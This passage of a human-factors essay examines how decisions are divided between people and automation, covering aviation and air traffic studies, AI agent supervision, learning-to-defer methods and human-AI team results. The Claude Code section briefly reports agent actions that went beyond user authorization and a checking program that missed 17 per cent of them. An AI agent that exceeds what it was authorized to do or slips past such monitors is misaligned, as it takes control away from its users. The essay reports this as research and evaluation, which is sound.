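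| Physiological signs | The operator's pupils widen, so software infers mental effort and offers help | Pupils also widen when the room gets darker |
| A model of workload | Software adds up the demands of the current tasks and finds the total too high | The model may describe an average operator, not this one today |

The alarm example comes from plans that the reactor company NuScale described to O'Hara and Higgins in 2016. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that designers combine several kinds of trigger, so that one can make up for the errors of another. Combining triggers should make the inference more reliable, but it makes the system harder to predict, because the operator has to keep track of several things that could set off a change.

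### False triggers and oscillation

Even an accurate detector can produce many false triggers if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded for three minutes of each hour, and the detector correctly detects 90 per cent of those minutes but wrongly reports overload in 5 per cent of the other 57. It will report overload correctly in about 2.7 minutes an hour and wrongly in about 2.9, so more than half of its reports will be false. The operator will lose tasks he or she was managing well, and will have trouble learning what triggers a change.

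An adaptive system can also *oscillate*, or switch back and forth. If software takes over a task whenever the operator's performance drops below a threshold, the help may raise performance above the threshold. The software then hands the task back, and performance drops again. O'Hara and Higgins warn that a system with a single threshold could change the division every few seconds. They expect the problem to be worse with physiological triggers, because measures such as heart rate can rise and fall quickly.

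To keep help from switching on and off repeatedly, designers usually set one threshold for adding it and a lower one for removing it, which is called *hysteresis*. They can also require the signal to stay past the threshold for a minimum time before anything changes. Both methods make the system steadier but slower to respond. If the minimum time is two minutes, an operator who is overloaded for 90 seconds gets no help.

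Steady switching can still surprise people. Each division of tasks is in effect a mode, and O'Hara and Higgins note that operators often miss mode changes. Operators may also lose help when conditions become difficult. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a system that runs normal operations at a level of automation the operators choose, but switches to manual operation if it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. The system doesn't control the plant's safety systems, and switching to manual is a sensible precaution if the software was designed only for normal conditions. But the operators then have to take over the automated tasks while dealing with an emergency.

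### Experiments with changes made by the machine

David Kaber and Mica Endsley (2004) tested whether switching automation on and off helps at all, leaving aside how a machine would choose when to switch. In *The Effects of Level of Automation and Adaptive Automation*, people did a simulated control task while monitoring a second display. The software switched on a schedule between manual control and a low, intermediate or high level of automation, so that the automation ran for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time. The researchers compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

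The level of automation mattered most for the main task. A low level gave the best performance, while intermediate levels improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The amount of time under automation mattered most for the second task. People monitored it better when the main task was automated for longer, presumably because they had more attention to spare. However, combining the low level with the longest time under automation did not give the best performance.

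The results support changing the division of decisions during operation, but a designer can't choose the level of automation and the timing of changes separately. They don't show that a machine can determine when to make a change, because the schedule didn't depend on how the person was doing.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009) reports an experiment in which university students supervised air and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission. They had to identify targets, plan routes, answer messages and notice changes on a map. One condition had no automation, and another always had software to recognize targets. In the adaptive condition, a trigger turned that software on only if the student was noticing too few changes. Both kinds of automation improved change detection and situation awareness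 and reduced workload. Adaptive automation improved change detection and reduced workload significantly more than constant automation.

This is better evidence for adaptive automation, because it shows an advantage over a fixed division with the same software. But the trigger was almost ideal, because the experimenters had built the changes into the map and knew exactly how many the student had missed. In real work, software that could detect what the operator had missed could often just point it out.

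### Experiments with changes made by the operator

Tyler Shaw and colleagues (2010) had students control three unmanned aircraft, using one to attack targets the others found. Some students did everything by hand. Others could choose between manual control and short automatic scripts. A third group could also choose full automation, but still had to approve each weapon launch. O'Hara and Higgins report that students with more options tracked more targets. When something happened that the automation couldn't handle, students took over the affected part of the job and automated more of the rest, but having more options didn't significantly change how quickly they dealt with the problem.

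It isn't clear that the freedom to choose was what helped, because the students with more options also had more automation, and nobody worked with a fixed amount of it. O'Hara and Higgins make the same objection.

The RoboFlag experiments separated the two more successfully. RoboFlag is a computer game in which a person directs a team of robots to capture an opponent's flag and bring it home while defending their own. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) used it to test a simple form of Miller's Playbook interface in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots*. A player could give robots an automated play, steer them with waypoints, or do both.

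In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. Players with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, players did better when they could use both plays and waypoints than when they could use only one, though they reported a slightly higher workload. This fits the idea that flexibility is useful but takes some effort to manage.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which varied in how broad an order the player could give and whether one order could go to several robots. The flexible interfaces were better when the player supervised four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. A separate computer simulation of the players' tasks predicted much the same differences in workload between interfaces. With more robots, a player presumably has more decisions to make about how to divide the work and less time for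 each. If so, adaptable automation may stop helping at about the point where people most need help.

### Comparing the two directly

Brian Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared both arrangements in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. Participants supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles and analysed the images the vehicles sent back. In the adaptable condition, participants set the level of automation themselves throughout the trial. In the adaptive condition, the level changed according to how well they performed on four types of task.

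Participants had a higher workload with adaptable automation, as the trade-off predicts, but they were better at noticing changes and more confident in their decisions. Their better detection of changes suggests that people who manage the division themselves are more aware of what is going on. However, Kidwell and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict the next change in automation, so the experiment tests the claim about unpredictability only indirectly.

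Other studies have found the opposite about performance. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies, six of them about driving. Performance tended to be better with adaptive automation, while situation awareness and trust tended to be better with adaptable automation. The findings on workload conflicted. In one study, people felt less workload when they controlled the changes. In another, which used objective measures as well as people's own ratings, workload was lower when the machine controlled the changes.

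The review also found problems with both arrangements. People disliked frequent adjustments by the machine and performed worse because of them. But when people controlled the automation, they tended to change it as little as possible, so they learned little about what it could do. They could also ask for help too late, because they didn't recognize the need or were too busy to choose a setting. One of the studies found that neither arrangement gave the best performance while maintaining situation awareness.

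Saghafian and colleagues describe tendencies across very different tasks without combining the results statistically, so their review can't show which arrangement is better. The answer probably depends on details that the labels don't specify. For example, an operator who can change the division with one switch has little extra work, and a machine that changes it twice a shift, at expected times, causes few surprises. Some recent designs are meant to provide the benefits of machine-initiated changes while limiting the surprise.

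### CODA's modes and thresholds

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes how CODA, the European digital assistant for controllers, would decide when to take on more work. CODA handles only supporting tasks, such as changing the code that identifies an aircraft on radar or preparing to hand a flight to the next sector. Controllers always keep aircraft apart themselves, and CODA may not take over any task for a flight that might be in conflict with another.

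The assistant has three modes. In manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In "Proactive-Light", it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In "Proactive-Strong", it takes the task, tells the controller and allows a short time for a veto. The researchers chose three modes because more would be harder to keep track of, and two would leave no option between doing a task by hand and letting the assistant take it.

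CODA chooses a mode from the traffic, the number of tasks, and the controller's mental state as estimated from physiological and other signs. It rates each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, and combines the two ratings:

score = (weight × current rating) + (weight × predicted rating)

The weights add up to 1. CODA then uses the highest of the three scores. Suppose the weights are equal, traffic is medium now, and the forecast alternates between medium and high. The score then alternates between 2 and 2.5. If CODA moved up to Proactive-Light at 2.5 and back down below that, it would switch with every new forecast. With a threshold of 1.5 for moving down, it stays in Proactive-Light. The score must also stay past a threshold for a minimum time before CODA switches.

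CODA can't enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, and it moves down a mode if the estimate becomes unreliable. This rule is meant to be cautious, but less automation isn't always safer for a controller who has come to rely on it. For example, a loose sensor in the middle of a traffic peak could leave the controller with more to do.

The six ratings each have three possible values, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, too many for anyone to memorize what CODA would do in each. The researchers therefore also trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to "increase", "decrease" or "no change". The path through the tree can provide a brief explanation, such as that traffic will soon be high.

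Three design workshops involved eight experienced controllers, all instructors. The prototype gave the controller five seconds to veto a task in Proactive-Strong. The two controllers who attended the last workshop called this "much too short" and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time until CODA had started on it. A controller in the middle of a radio call could easily miss a five-second window, and the veto would then be of little use.

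The controllers also wanted about five minutes' notice of a change of mode, because they plan that far ahead. They would then expect the change, if the forecast was correct. But if CODA kept revising the forecast, the controller would have one more changing display to watch. Veyrié and colleagues designed the system around these requests but did not measure whether it reduced workload or surprise.

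### Choosing when to ask

*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, considers a different situation, in which highly autonomous software already controls the traffic and reaches the limit of what it is allowed to decide. The paper proposes that the software then consult the controller as a colleague might, by asking a question that the controller can answer without taking over. In most designs, the software would instead raise an alarm or hand the problem over.

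In their example, two aircraft will pass less than the required five nautical miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would take it 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A left turn would be within the rules but longer. If the software asked the controller whether to turn left or right, the controller would have to study the two flights. Instead, it asks whether the aircraft may fly closer to the boundary than usual, and adds that there is no conflicting traffic on the other side. The controller only has to decide whether to request an exception from the neighbouring controller.

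The designer fixes this level of detail in advance, so the controller always knows what sort of question to expect, but the timing is flexible. The software works out the latest moment at which an answer would still be useful, and asks early enough to give the controller a fixed minimum time to think. The controller sets a limit on how early it can ask. Within this period, the software looks for a convenient moment based on the controller's eye movements and use of the system. For example, if the aircraft must turn in six minutes, the controller needs at least one minute to think, and the limit is five minutes, the software can ask at any time from one to five minutes before the answer is due.

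If no convenient moment comes, or the controller doesn't answer, the software makes the left turn, and the aircraft flies a few extra miles. Nylin and colleagues limit the method to cases like this, where the second-best solution is safe, and leave critical problems to alarms and backup systems.

The method avoids a sudden handover, but it can still surprise controllers. If the software acts without consulting a busy controller, the controller may see the aircraft turn left and wonder why. The software must also detect when it has reached its limit, which it can't do in a case its designers didn't imagine. Nylin and colleagues worked through a single scenario in a simulator. They scripted the aircraft's movements because the software doesn't exist yet, and no controllers tested the method.

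### Consent and transparency in a US Army study

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested how software should take over tasks from pilots and hand them back. Twenty-four qualified Army aviators each did four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulation. They had to keep a moving circle on a target, manage fuel, respond to warning lights and retune radios. The software could take over any of these tasks, but it did them only about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

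The researchers thought physiological signs were still too unreliable as triggers, so they used a model that gave a workload score to each of 192 combinations of tasks. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation would help most. When it fell below a lower limit, the software picked a task to return to the person.

In two of the sessions the software made these changes itself, and the aviators could neither refuse them nor make their own. In the other two it only suggested them, by changing the colour of a switch, and the aviators decided whether to make them. In one session of each kind, a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that set off a change. The researchers called these sessions "transparent" and the ones without the panel "opaque".

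From time to time, the simulation froze and participants answered questions about the situation. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1 for *perception*, or knowing the current readings, and *comprehension*, or understanding what was going on.

| Who made the change | Panel | Perception | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviator, after a suggestion | Hidden | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Aviator, after a suggestion | Shown | 0.60 | 0.82 |
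| Software | Hidden | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Software | Shown | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Pilots understood the situation better when they themselves changed which tasks were automated, but they were better at reporting the current readings when the software made the changes. Part of the difference in comprehension may come from the questions, one of which asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People can presumably remember a switch they pressed more easily than one that changed by itself. Still, the question is relevant, because people may lose track of who is doing what when the software makes the changes.

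Aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated if they had agreed to automate it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater trust. But aviators may have kept looking at the task in the other sessions because the software could return it to them at any moment. The aviators' ratings of trust and workload did not differ significantly between the sessions.

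The findings about the panel are harder to accept, because the averages in the report seem to contradict the conclusion about multitasking. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and harmed multitasking, and they recommend hiding it by default during demanding flights. Yet on a multitasking measure where higher is better, aviators scored 0.76 and 0.83 with the panel and 0.62 and 0.64 without it. With the panel, they were also slightly better at responding to warning lights and much better at predicting what would happen next. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is poor evidence for hiding information, though it is still reasonable evidence for asking for consent.

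### How people supervise AI agents

Users of AI agents now change the division of work many times a day. An *AI agent* is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally asks permission before actions that could do damage. The user can approve each action, let the agent proceed without asking, or interrupt it. This is adaptable automation because the user decides how much to hand over.

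*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) compared how the company's staff used Claude Code in February and August 2025. The longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input in a session rose from an average of about 10 to about 21, and the average number of times a person gave it instructions fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Claude Code had also improved and people were giving it somewhat harder tasks, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from greater trust.

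In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one human message and the next.) Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in or, in Miller's terms, from approval authority to override authority.

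This could mean that experienced users supervise more skilfully, saving their attention for when it matters. But someone who approves every step has less reason to interrupt, so experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes. People who keep using the agent may also differ from those who give up early. Anthropic didn't measure whether users stepped in at the right time.

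On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions can return control to users without requiring them to monitor the agent constantly, much as Nylin and colleagues intend, but only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

When an agent asks permission for every risky action, a user who nearly always says yes may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of requests, though many of those were probably harmless. As an alternative to asking the user, Anthropic had a second program check each action and block the dangerous ones, so that software decides when the agent may proceed. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized, the second program missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could be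 between about 9 and 30 per cent.

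## Measuring and calculating a division of decisions

Designers can compare ways of dividing decisions before choosing one, either by simulating the work each division would leave to a person or by calculating how many errors each would produce. Both methods depend on assumptions about how people behave, which are harder to check than assumptions about software.

When software is easy to change, designers can also test several versions on real users. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019) suggests defining versions with more and less automation, then measuring the quality of the results and the human effort for each. The paper applies this method to a tool for extracting information from people's written ideas. Building several versions of an airliner would be too expensive, so aircraft designers need to learn more from simulation.

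### Simulating four ways to fly an approach

Between 2006 and 2010, NASA funded a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology to measure how well a division of work suits the people in it. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation* describes how the researchers simulated a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles. They broke the work into small actions, such as checking the altitude or lowering the flaps. For each action, they specified how long it takes, what information it requires, who performs it and who is responsible for the outcome.

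The pilot was also a model. In different runs it could handle 3, 7 or 50 actions at once, and when it reached its limit it postponed the least important ones, usually monitoring. It had three styles of working. An "opportunistic" pilot made only essential checks, a "tactical" one checked at regular intervals, and a "strategic" one tried to anticipate what would come next.

The researchers compared four divisions of work:

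- **Highly automated:** controllers send instructions directly to the flight management system, which no airliner yet allowed.
- **Mostly automated:** the pilot receives the instructions and programs them into the system.
- **Mixed:** the automation follows the route over the ground, and the pilot manages height and speed.
- **Mostly manual:** the pilot sets every target for heading, height and speed, though the autopilot still flies the aircraft to those targets.

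The simulations tested each division on a normal descent, a late clearance to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. With all the variations, there were 360 flights.

The project used eight kinds of measure. The researchers measured workload by the number of actions the pilot took and how long they lasted. *Coherence* was the percentage of functions that belonged entirely to the pilot or entirely to the automation. A *mismatch between responsibility and authority* was a function that the automation carried out but the pilot was responsible for. The *stability* of the pilot's work depended on how many actions were a complete surprise or had uncertain timing. The researchers also measured interruptions, time spent outside the conditions the automation could handle, and how well the flight went. Finally, they judged for themselves whether each division suited each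 style of pilot.

| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight, with no practical limit on capacity | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Coherence | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions with a mismatch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Checklists or briefings interrupted per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The mixed division gave the most work to the pilot, who had to operate one half of the system and monitor the other. The highly automated division needed 30 per cent fewer actions than the mostly manual one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Johnson concludes that automation changed the kind of work without reducing the amount. That conclusion is too strong, because the averages combine pilots with very different styles, which could easily hide a real difference. Significance tests also mean little here, since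 the flights vary only in the ways the researchers chose.

The change in the nature of the work is clearer. Most of the pilot's work in the two more automated divisions was monitoring, so those divisions relied most on a task that an overloaded or opportunistic pilot dropped first.

The count of mismatches depends on a debatable assumption that the autopilot is responsible for basic control of heading, airspeed and vertical speed. The researchers assumed this because regulators certify the autopilot for those tasks. Amy Pritchett, who originally led the project, has since taken a stricter view, saying in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that a person "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". On that view, each division has three more mismatches, so the counts become 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order stays the same, but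 even in the mostly manual cockpit the pilot is responsible for work that a machine does.

The measure of stability comes closest to testing Miller and Parasuraman's claim that people can foresee less when they hand over more. The pilot failed to foresee a larger percentage of actions in the two more automated divisions, as Miller and Parasuraman would expect. But those divisions also had fewer actions in total, which raises the percentage even if the number of unforeseen actions stays the same. For example, 100 unforeseen actions would be 18 per cent of 543 but only 13 per cent of 773. The result is therefore weak support for the claim. It also concerns whether pilots could foresee their own work, not whether they could foresee what the aircraft would do.

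No division performed best in every scenario. After a late clearance to descend, the more manual divisions broke fewer height and speed restrictions because the pilot could immediately command a steep descent. In a tailwind, the more automated divisions did better because the computer constantly corrected the flight path. The first result follows from an assumption that the pilot wouldn't notice a descent-rate limit programmed into the computer. This assumption is plausible, but the simulation can't confirm it.

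Johnson recommends comparing the results with those of real pilots. The simulated pilot never forgot an interrupted task and never changed style during a flight. The researchers found it hard to simulate a completely unexpected event because they had to write the pilot's response in advance. The method is most useful for finding a division that looks bad even with a well-behaved pilot, such as one that requires 900 actions when another requires 540.

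### Searching for a safe level of automation

A simulation covers only the cases that somebody chose to run. *Formal synthesis* instead searches every case that a model allows, looking for a strategy that keeps the system safe in all of them. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, used it to work out when a car should overrule its driver. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and software jointly control something physical.)

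The work started with a simulated driver, based on a psychological model of perception, memory and decision. The driver's task was to keep a steady gap behind another car on a single-lane road. An algorithm presented the driver with sequences of larger and smaller gaps, recorded the responses and built a simpler model of the driver with 13 states. Each state had one response to each of four gap sizes, making 52 transitions.

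The researchers then treated driving as a game. The automation chose some of the moves, while the driver, the car in front and errors in the sensors determined the rest. The automation had a winning strategy if it could keep the car from reaching the one in front regardless of the other moves. If a designer finds no such strategy, they need to give the automation more authority, such as the power to brake as well as warn, or improve the model of the driver, and then search again.

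The resulting strategy left the driver alone when the gap was safe, gave a warning when there was some risk, and braked when the risk was high. In principle, a designer could use this method to find the least authority the system needs to keep the car safe, by first trying a version that can only warn. The published example covers only a car that can both warn and brake, so it doesn't show whether warnings alone would have been enough.

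The guarantee also applies only to the driver in the model, who always responds in the same way to the same history of gaps. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose checking each strategy against the full simulated driver and improving the model when it fails, but they had not yet done this or tested the strategy with people. At one point in their sample of the results, the driver chooses to slow down but the car speeds up, although the automation is in the mode that should leave the driver's choice alone. The two figures may come from different moments, but a designer would want to know whether they do before relying on the strategy.

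### When the machine should ask

Many decisions come as a series of separate cases, such as X-rays, loan applications or flights that need a new route. The machine can then decide some cases and refer the others to a person, which is called *deferral*. The machine should decide a case itself when

machine's chance of error × cost of the error < person's chance of error × cost of the error + cost of asking

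Suppose a bad route causes 100 minutes of delay. For one flight, the software has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a bad route and the traffic manager has a 6 per cent chance. The expected delay is 10 minutes if the software decides and 6 minutes if the manager does. If asking the manager takes 3 minutes, the expected total is 9 minutes, so the software should ask. If the manager is busy and asking takes 5 minutes, the total rises to 11 minutes, so the software should decide.

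The rule applies to each case separately, and looking only at averages can mean missing the best division. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are routine and 100 are unusual. The machine errs on 4 per cent of the routine cases and 30 per cent of the unusual ones, while the person errs on 8 per cent and 12 per cent respectively.

| Who decides | Errors on routine cases | Errors on unusual cases | Total |
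|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Person alone | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Perfect split: machine takes routine cases, person takes unusual ones | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Machine refers only 60 of the unusual cases | 36 | 19.2 | 55.2 |
| Perfect split, but the person is out of practice | 36 | 35 | 71 |

The machine does better than the person when each works alone, but the perfect split does much better than either because each takes the cases it handles best. This split requires the machine to recognize which cases are unusual. If it refers only 60 of the 100 unusual cases to the person, it gets 12 of the other 40 wrong, and the person gets 7.2 of the 60 wrong. Pritchett told Aerospace America that most autonomous systems can't recognize their own limits and call for help. In this example, such a system would refer very few of the 100.

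Each unusual case that the machine refers to a person saves 0.18 errors on average. If an error wastes 100 minutes, referring an unusual case is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 18 minutes. Referring a routine case by mistake adds 0.04 errors, so 270 such mistakes would cancel the benefit of referring 60 unusual cases, even without counting the person's time.

The last row shows what happens if the person falls out of practice, as Bainbridge feared, and gets 35 per cent of the unusual cases wrong. The person is then worse than the machine at the cases it refers, so the perfect split is worse than the machine alone. It is also worse than the imperfect split, which would now produce 69 errors.

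A designer can also use these figures to decide how many routine cases to give the person for practice. The loss of skill adds 23 errors, and each routine case given to the person adds 0.04. Giving the person 200 routine cases would therefore add 8 errors, for a total of only 56, if this much practice kept the person's error rate on unusual cases at 12 per cent. It might not, since routine cases may teach little about unusual ones.

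These totals count every error equally. If an error on an unusual case does ten times as much harm, the total is 336 for the machine alone and 192 for the person alone, so the person becomes the better choice of the two.

### From rejecting to learning to defer

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analysed when such a machine should reject a character and leave it for a person to check. If misreading a character is ten times as bad as having a person check it, the machine should read the character only when its probability of being right is at least 90 per cent. Chow proved that no other rule gives fewer errors for the same number of rejections, if the machine's probabilities are correct.

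Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, as though the person checking were equally good at every character. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel (2018) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly*. Suppose a program is 70 per cent sure of a diagnosis, but the doctor is right about such patients only 60 per cent of the time. Under Chow's rule with a 90 per cent threshold, the program would refer the patient to someone more likely to be wrong. In *learning to defer*, the program uses data to learn which cases the person judges better. Madras and colleagues found that this could make the combined decisions more accurate or fairer, even when the person was biased or inconsistent. They used simulated people in their experiments.

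Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train one program to do both jobs. It divides a total score of 1 among the possible answers and an extra option, "defer". For each training case, the penalty is

−log(score of the correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(score of "defer")

Training therefore always raises the score of the correct answer, and raises the score of "defer" only when the expert was right. Suppose that, for a certain kind of case, one answer is right 70 per cent of the time, the other 30 per cent, and the expert 90 per cent. With enough data, the scores settle in proportion to these percentages, at about 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Defer" has the highest score, so the program passes the case to the expert. If the expert were right only 60 per cent of the time, the program would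 give the first answer.

This requires records of the expert's decisions on many cases, which are expensive to collect. Cuong Nguyen, Thanh-Toan Do and Gustavo Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, developed a method that works when each expert has judged only some of the cases. It also lets the designer set how much of the work goes to each expert and to the program. Without this control, the program could refer most of the difficult cases to the best expert, who would soon be overloaded and make worse decisions.

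Once a system is in use, it is hard to tell whether deferring to a person helps, because people usually record only one decision for each case. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. If the program refers every case below a set level of confidence to a person, an evaluator can compare results just above and just below that level, where the cases should be nearly alike. This estimates the effect of deferring in borderline cases, but not in the most unusual ones, where a person may help most.

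A program can also assign high confidence to a wrong decision and so not refer it to a person. Similarly, the program that checks Claude Code's actions let some unauthorized ones through.

### Aborted take-offs

In some decisions, pausing to ask becomes more harmful within seconds. When an engine fails during a take-off, the pilot must either stop on the runway or continue into the air. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculates beforehand. OGHFA's *Rejected Takeoff*, from a guide to human factors for aircraft operators, explains that a pilot who decides to stop must begin by V1. If the pilot begins later and runway length limits V1, the aircraft will run off the end. V1 is also the lowest speed from which the aircraft can safely continue with a failed engine.

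Suppose V1 is 150 knots, the aircraft gains 4 knots a second, and the pilot takes 2.5 seconds to recognize a failure and start braking. If the engine fails at 120 knots, the pilot has time to act, and perhaps to judge whether the warning is genuine. If it fails at 145 knots, the aircraft will reach 155 before the pilot brakes. A computer that reacted in a quarter of a second would start braking at 146. (The rules for calculating V1 already allow a short time for the pilot to react, so the problem mainly affects pilots who take longer than that.)

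In 2000 Inagaki analysed this choice with a probability model. He proved, within the model, that authority should shift between the pilot and the computer according to the situation, rather than always resting with one of them. It should pass to the computer when too little time remains for the pilot to decide and act. Under the deferral rule, asking the pilot at 145 knots is nearly as bad as making a wrong decision, because the answer will arrive too late to use.

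The analysis is a good argument against a rule that people must always have final authority, but it doesn't show that a particular computer is ready for the job. The computer might brake hard because of a faulty sensor. The pilot would also have to know, within a second or two, that authority had changed. Otherwise the pilot might try to continue while the computer tried to stop, a conflict like the one between the controller and TCAS over Überlingen.

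Designers can help people make decisions without transferring authority to the computer. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that displaying "Go" or "Abort" after an engine failure was more effective than a conventional interface. The pilot does not have to work out the right choice from a warning and a speed, but still needs time to react to the message.

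Airliners also influence this decision by withholding information. If an engine catches fire after V1, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed, according to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (2003). The pilot still has full authority to stop, but the delay keeps the bell from prompting a dangerous attempt to do so.

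### Do people and AI do better together?

The perfect split in the worked example beats both the person and the machine, but real combinations often don't. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared each combination with whichever had done better alone, the person or the AI.

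On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone by 0.64. Adding the AI helped where people outperformed it, but adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

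Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the two examples, but the experiments differed in many other ways. The standard of comparison is also slightly too high, because choosing the better of two measured scores partly selects for luck.

The meta-analysis is strong evidence that people often use AI advice badly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether it works to divide the cases between them, as deferral does. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision in every case. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task beforehand. On average, those combinations outperformed the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the true effect could have been a large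 loss or a large gain.

Later studies of computer advice have found similar results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use a chatbot scored 76 per cent and the others scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

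*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, 2025) compared giving people an AI's advice with dividing the cases between people and the AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, people gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and made less effort when the AI seemed confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions in those uncertain cases had almost no further benefit.

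The largest test of dividing cases comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial placed about 106,000 women in two groups. In one group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, against 5.0 with ordinary double reading, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which radiologists may have missed at the earlier screening. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which was enough to show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse.

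This is much better evidence than a laboratory study, because it comes from real patients and the researchers waited to see what had gone undetected. But in no group did the software decide alone, so the trial can't show that the combination did better than both radiologists alone and the software alone. It also can't separate the benefit of dividing the cases from that of marking suspicious areas. And a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, which is a more cautious division than letting the software decide the cases that are easy for it.

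### What the calculations leave out

A test on 1,000 cases, such as a short trial of air traffic software, will probably miss a rare event. Suppose the machine always mishandles something that happens once in 100,000 cases and does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary errors. This event adds as much expected harm as 100 ordinary errors per 1,000 cases, more than the 66 errors the machine makes in the worked example. To include such an event in the calculation, a designer has to think of it and guess how often it happens.

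Error rates also change after the designer has measured them, as the machine gets updates, the mix of cases shifts, and the division itself gives the person more or less practice. To track these changes, a manager could send a random 2 per cent of cases to both the person and the machine. In the example, that is 20 cases in every 1,000, and only about two of them would be unusual, so the manager would need about 50,000 cases to collect 100 unusual ones. The person's skill could change long before then. Testing the person on stored or simulated unusual cases would be quicker, if those cases resembled the real ones closely enough.

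The deferral rule also treats equally serious errors as interchangeable, whether the person or the machine makes them. The people involved may not, because somebody has to answer for each error. In the worked example, the person might have to answer for the 12 errors the machine made in the 40 unusual cases it never referred.

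## What it takes to keep people in control

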